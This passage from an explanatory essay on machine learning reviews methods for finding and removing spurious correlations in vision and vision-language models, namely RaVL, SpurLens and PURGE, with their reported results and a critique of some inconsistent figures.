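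RaVL needs evaluation images labelled by class, but not by spurious feature. It works as follows:

1. Cut each image into regions and use the model to turn each region into a vector.
2. Group similar regions into clusters, so that flowers might form one and wings another.
3. For each cluster, look at misclassified images from classes on which the model does worse when the cluster is present. Measure how often the region that most resembles the wrong class belongs to the cluster, and discard clusters where this is below 25%.
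4. Rank the remaining clusters by how much their presence changes accuracy within each class.

For a class $y$, the ranking uses

$$G^y = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the number of images with the cluster and the accuracy on them, and $n_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the same for images without it. Suppose 80 butterfly pictures contain flowers and 20 don't, with accuracies of 95% and 55%. The difference is 0.40, but the first factor reduces it to 0.16 because one of the groups is small. RaVL adds up the absolute values for all classes.

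Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models that had each learned a planted correlation. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions RaVL ranked highest contained the planted feature. Random ranking achieved 21.2%, and the four earlier methods they tried did slightly worse than random. When they kept only the models with the strongest shortcuts, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best earlier method reached 42.0%.

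RaVL had two advantages in these tests. Its regions came from the datasets' own outlines of objects, and the planted feature was not correlated with the class in the evaluation images. Such an evaluation set is effectively a second environment, so RaVL's success doesn't contradict the theorem.

RaVL also found possible spurious features in models that Varma and colleagues had not altered. One medical model was 15.3 points more accurate at recognising an enlarged heart when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing, which are clearly a spurious feature. A version of CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate at recognising a fast food restaurant when the picture contained a sign with text. The sign is harder to call spurious, since people also use signs to recognise restaurants. RaVL can measure how much a feature affects accuracy, but a person still has to decide whether the feature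 is spurious.

The second half of RaVL retrains the model to associate the correct class with regions not flagged as suspicious, and to weaken its association with the flagged ones. In the cases where discovery had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for standard training and 37.7% for the best alternative. On a larger set of cases where discovery was less precise, RaVL beat the best alternative by only 1.3 points.

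### Asking a language model for suspects

SpurLens (Hosseini and colleagues) uses a language model to propose objects that often appear with a target object. A detector then ranks images by how clearly they show each proposed cue. In a check on 45 classes, people largely agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on this to remove shortcuts as well as find them. Its method, PURGE, has three versions, of which PURGE-M is the closest to SpurLens. GPT-4 proposes nine cues for each object, and PURGE-M selects the one that most affects the model's behaviour, which for a boat might be water.

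PURGE-M then divides images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the cue. If the object is a boat and the cue is water, it trains the model to keep answering "yes" when asked if there is a boat in pictures of boats without water, and to give "yes" a lower probability in pictures of water without boats. The second part is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing certain outputs. The penalty on "yes" weakens as its probability falls, so the training is less likely to damage the rest of the model.

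The paper's training set had about 16,000 examples covering the 80 object types in COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs. On held-out images, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The next table gives accuracy for each group on images from the part of COCO used to build the training data.

| Image contains | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
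|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 60% | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Object only | 52% | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| Cue only | 32% | 59% | 46% | 63% |
| Neither | 45% | 70% | 58% | 75% |

All four groups improved by similar amounts, which suggests that the models mainly got better at recognising objects. When the object was absent, the presence of the cue lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 13 points before training and 11 after. For Qwen3-VL, the drop was 12 points both times, so there is little sign that either model became less sensitive to the cue. Training on the same number of ordinary questions about objects would show how much the careful choice of images contributed.

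LLaVA also mentioned absent objects in fewer of its captions after training (11.3%, down from 41.2%), so the benefit extended beyond yes/no questions. The other two versions of PURGE reduced this rate to 18.3% and 20.3%. One trains on objects cut out of their backgrounds and on backgrounds without the objects, while the other sorts examples by the model's errors.

Some of the paper's other figures are puzzling. POPE, a test of whether models report absent objects, has three parts that should get progressively harder, but unmodified LLaVA's scores rose across them, from 67.2% to 70.0% to 77.6%. The paper also gives two accuracies for LLaVA with PURGE-M on the same benchmark of spurious cues, 71.9% and 78.3%. Its comparison with RaVL is not like for like, because RaVL's score matches one from Varma and colleagues' tests, which used different images and models.

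The quality of the image groups also depends on the tools. A second detector confirmed the intended contents in 91% to 96% of the PURGE-M images it checked, but in only 80% of images from which an editing program was supposed to have removed the object. The paper reports that its own review of a tenth of the generated data found no errors, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure.

Language models are most likely to name cues that people would also think of, such as water for a boat, and would probably miss a Chinese watermark for cardboard boxes. They can also identify the wrong cue, and annotators agreed with only a small share of the cues that GPT-4o named for SpuriVerse.

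### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One could object that the two worlds are unrealistically symmetrical. In practice, the shortcut is usually the easier cue, as Nam and colleagues found. A method that treats the easier cue as the shortcut might therefore be right most of the time, though not always.

This is a reasonable bet, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Lin and colleagues say such assumptions probably explain why existing methods work, and they ask researchers to state them openly. But in the two-worlds example, if text is easier to learn, a method that rejects the easier cue will reject the text in both worlds, which is correct only in world B.

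The easier cue is sometimes the intended one. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and it is a good way to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones. EIIL failed on the digits with stable colour because it treated the easier cue as spurious.

Nobody knows how often ease of learning correctly identifies shortcuts that people haven't noticed. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds can't measure this, because researchers built them around cues they already knew to be spurious and easy to learn. I expect ease of learning to be a less reliable sign of a shortcut in reward models than in bird photographs, because some easily learned features of a response's text are legitimate evidence.

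Li and colleagues made a similar assumption when they treated whatever a text-only model could learn as suspect. The evidence supporting this assumption is that their models did better on preference datasets from other sources, which the training data alone could not have shown. A suspected visual cue could be checked the same way, by training with and without the correction and comparing the two models on several other datasets, with one dataset held back for the final test.
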